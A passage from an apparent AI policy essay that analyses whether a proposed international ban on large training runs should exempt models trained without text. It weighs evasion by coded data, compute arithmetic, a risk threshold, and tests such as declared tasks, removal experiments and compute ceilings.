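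Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. A company could replace each letter with a coloured square or a made-up symbol that text-detection software wouldn't recognise. The order of the symbols would still carry most of what a language model learns from. Inspectors could look for footage that resembles nothing a camera would record, but simulated worlds often look strange for innocent reasons. They could also compare the model's error on ordinary sentences with its error on scrambled ones. A lower error on the ordinary sentences would be good evidence that the model had learned some language, although a model trained on text in an unusual code could still pass the test.

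Text could also arrive after the exempt training had finished. Under the draft, anyone may do a run below 10²² FLOP without approval, and for a model with 10 billion weights that is enough for

10²² ÷ (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ tokens

of text, or about 125 billion words. That is more than half of what GPT-3 learned from. With approval, further training could go up to 10²³ FLOP, which would allow ten times as much. An exemption based on the first corpus would therefore need to restrict everything done with the model later, and that would be very hard to enforce if the company published the weights.

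This loophole matters more if what a model learns from video also helps it with text. Tong and colleagues found that adding half a trillion tokens of video barely improved a model's predictions of new text. If that holds for larger models, combining video and text would produce a model little better at abstract work than one trained on the text alone. But adding language would still give people a way to use whatever the model had learned from video.

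### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can make two mistakes: exempting a model that turns out to be general, or banning one that would have been useful and safe. Let p be the probability that the exemption leads to a dangerous general model that would not otherwise exist, H the harm from such a model, and B the benefit of allowing the exempt research. The exemption is worth having only if

p < B / H

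If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, p must be below 0.1%. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, so they would want p much lower. Someone who expected, at worst, a powerful but controllable system would accept a larger risk.

The evidence so far suggests p is small for models of today's size. No model trained without text has shown much ability at mathematics or programming outside fixed rules, and there are good reasons to think text is a more efficient way to learn them. But this evidence can't support a figure as low as 0.1% for much larger models, because hardly anyone has trained one without text.

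An exemption would also change the conditions that produced this record. Video and simulation have had less money and attention than text, and a ban on large text runs would push companies, chips and researchers towards whatever remained legal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) similarly argues that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the conditions for ending a ban, whatever the purpose of those conditions. Finke also observes that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate measures of risk. The absence of text is easier to check than generality, but only loosely related to it.

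The first mistake would be hard to undo. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using a model once its weights were public, which is one reason they want to stop dangerous training before it happens. But their draft lets the director of the technical body tighten the compute limits immediately for up to 30 days. That would help if a video model showed unexpected abilities partway through training, provided inspectors were testing for them.

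The second mistake would also do harm, because better driving systems could prevent crashes and capable robots could do dangerous or exhausting work. But much of this research would fit under the draft's limits without an exemption. AdA's training may have used too little compute to need approval. Training a model with 10 billion weights on half a million hours of physical work, about as much as Generalist AI used for GEN-1, would take roughly 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP on the assumptions above. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a robot might need four million hours of human video to reach a 90% success rate in altered surroundings. Training a model of the same size on that much video would take about 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban's threshold.

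Robot models built on existing networks would reach a limit sooner, because the draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. In the same example, that ceiling allows only about 450,000 hours of video. An exemption for models trained without text would not help the developers of these robot models, because the video generators and vision-language models they start from have already learned from text.

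Exempting models trained without text would deny the exemption to most of the robots and cars that people want to protect, while allowing an enormous model trained on silent footage of all kinds. Exempting systems by use, as the draft proposes, suits the purpose better, but someone would have to decide whether a system really is limited to that use.

### Testing for narrowness directly

After the draft appeared, a reader suggested several rough ways to draw the line, hoping to prompt better ones. The suggestions concerned the research restrictions but could also apply to training exemptions. One of the drafters replied that the team did not yet have good answers about the details and might work on them next.

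The simplest suggestion was that developers should **declare a task** narrower than predicting text, such as driving or predicting how proteins interact. Predicting video would also have to count as too broad. A declaration alone is easy to abuse, because a developer could declare driving and train a broader model that can also learn to drive, as FDM-1 did after brief extra training. The declared task should therefore limit the training data as well as the product. For example, an inspector could reasonably question a driving company that trained its model on footage of spreadsheets.

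A second idea was to require **removal experiments**, in which developers take out the knowledge specific to the task and show that the system stops working. This suits a program with separate parts, such as a map and a set of traffic rules. In a large neural network, the knowledge is spread through the weights, so developers would have to retrain the model without the relevant data. If a driving model learned to drive almost as quickly after training on footage with no roads in it, most of its ability would come from something general. The experiment would be informative, but it could cost nearly as much as the original training and would itself be the kind of large training run on broad data that the ban is supposed to prevent. Testing smaller copies of the model would be safer but might miss abilities that appear only at full size.

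The reader also proposed banning any system that transfers, meaning that other researchers could copy it into another field and have it work well. If this rule applied to network designs, it would ban nearly everything, since transformers work on text, images, DNA and robot movements. The rule makes more sense for trained models, but it still depends on which fields count. DINOv2 learned from images without text and works well as the starting point for a robot, and that kind of transfer is little cause for concern. It would be much more worrying if a model's training helped it learn mathematics or programming faster.

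Testing for that kind of transfer measures capability, which is a ban's real concern. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by capability than by compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The Commission gives a similar reason for its own approach. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and may use benchmarks in future.

A model trained without text is especially hard to test. It would fail any exam written in words, however capable it was, so a low score on the usual benchmarks would not show that it was incapable. Its results could also depend on how the testers posed the problem, as Veo 3's results depended on the wording of the prompt. A fairer test would be whether the model learned an invented formal notation faster than a similar network that had seen no video, but even this would reveal only the abilities that someone thought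 to test.

A **compute ceiling** doesn't depend on a theory about text or on the testers' imagination. It also covers every kind of data, which makes it the safest of these tests against surprises from video or simulation. But it bans large models even if they are narrow, and it becomes less strict as methods improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites pretraining compute as an example of a measure that stopped working well, and Finke notes that a cap alone would not pause progress. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to stay equally strict. A fixed limit on exempt runs would loosen at the same rate.

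The tests work better together. Suppose the company in the example asks to train on ten million hours of road footage for self-driving cars. It could declare the task, show that nearly all the footage comes from roads, and accept a ceiling of, say, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this run and a ban on later training for other purposes. The text on road signs and shop fronts in the footage would do little harm. Inspectors could take a copy of the model at intervals, try to teach it simple programming, and compare it with earlier copies. The draft agreement already lets them request such copies and pause a run if the results are worrying. If the same company asked to train on ten million hours of silent video of everything people do, it could meet a no-text rule more easily than the driving project, but it would have no narrow task to declare.
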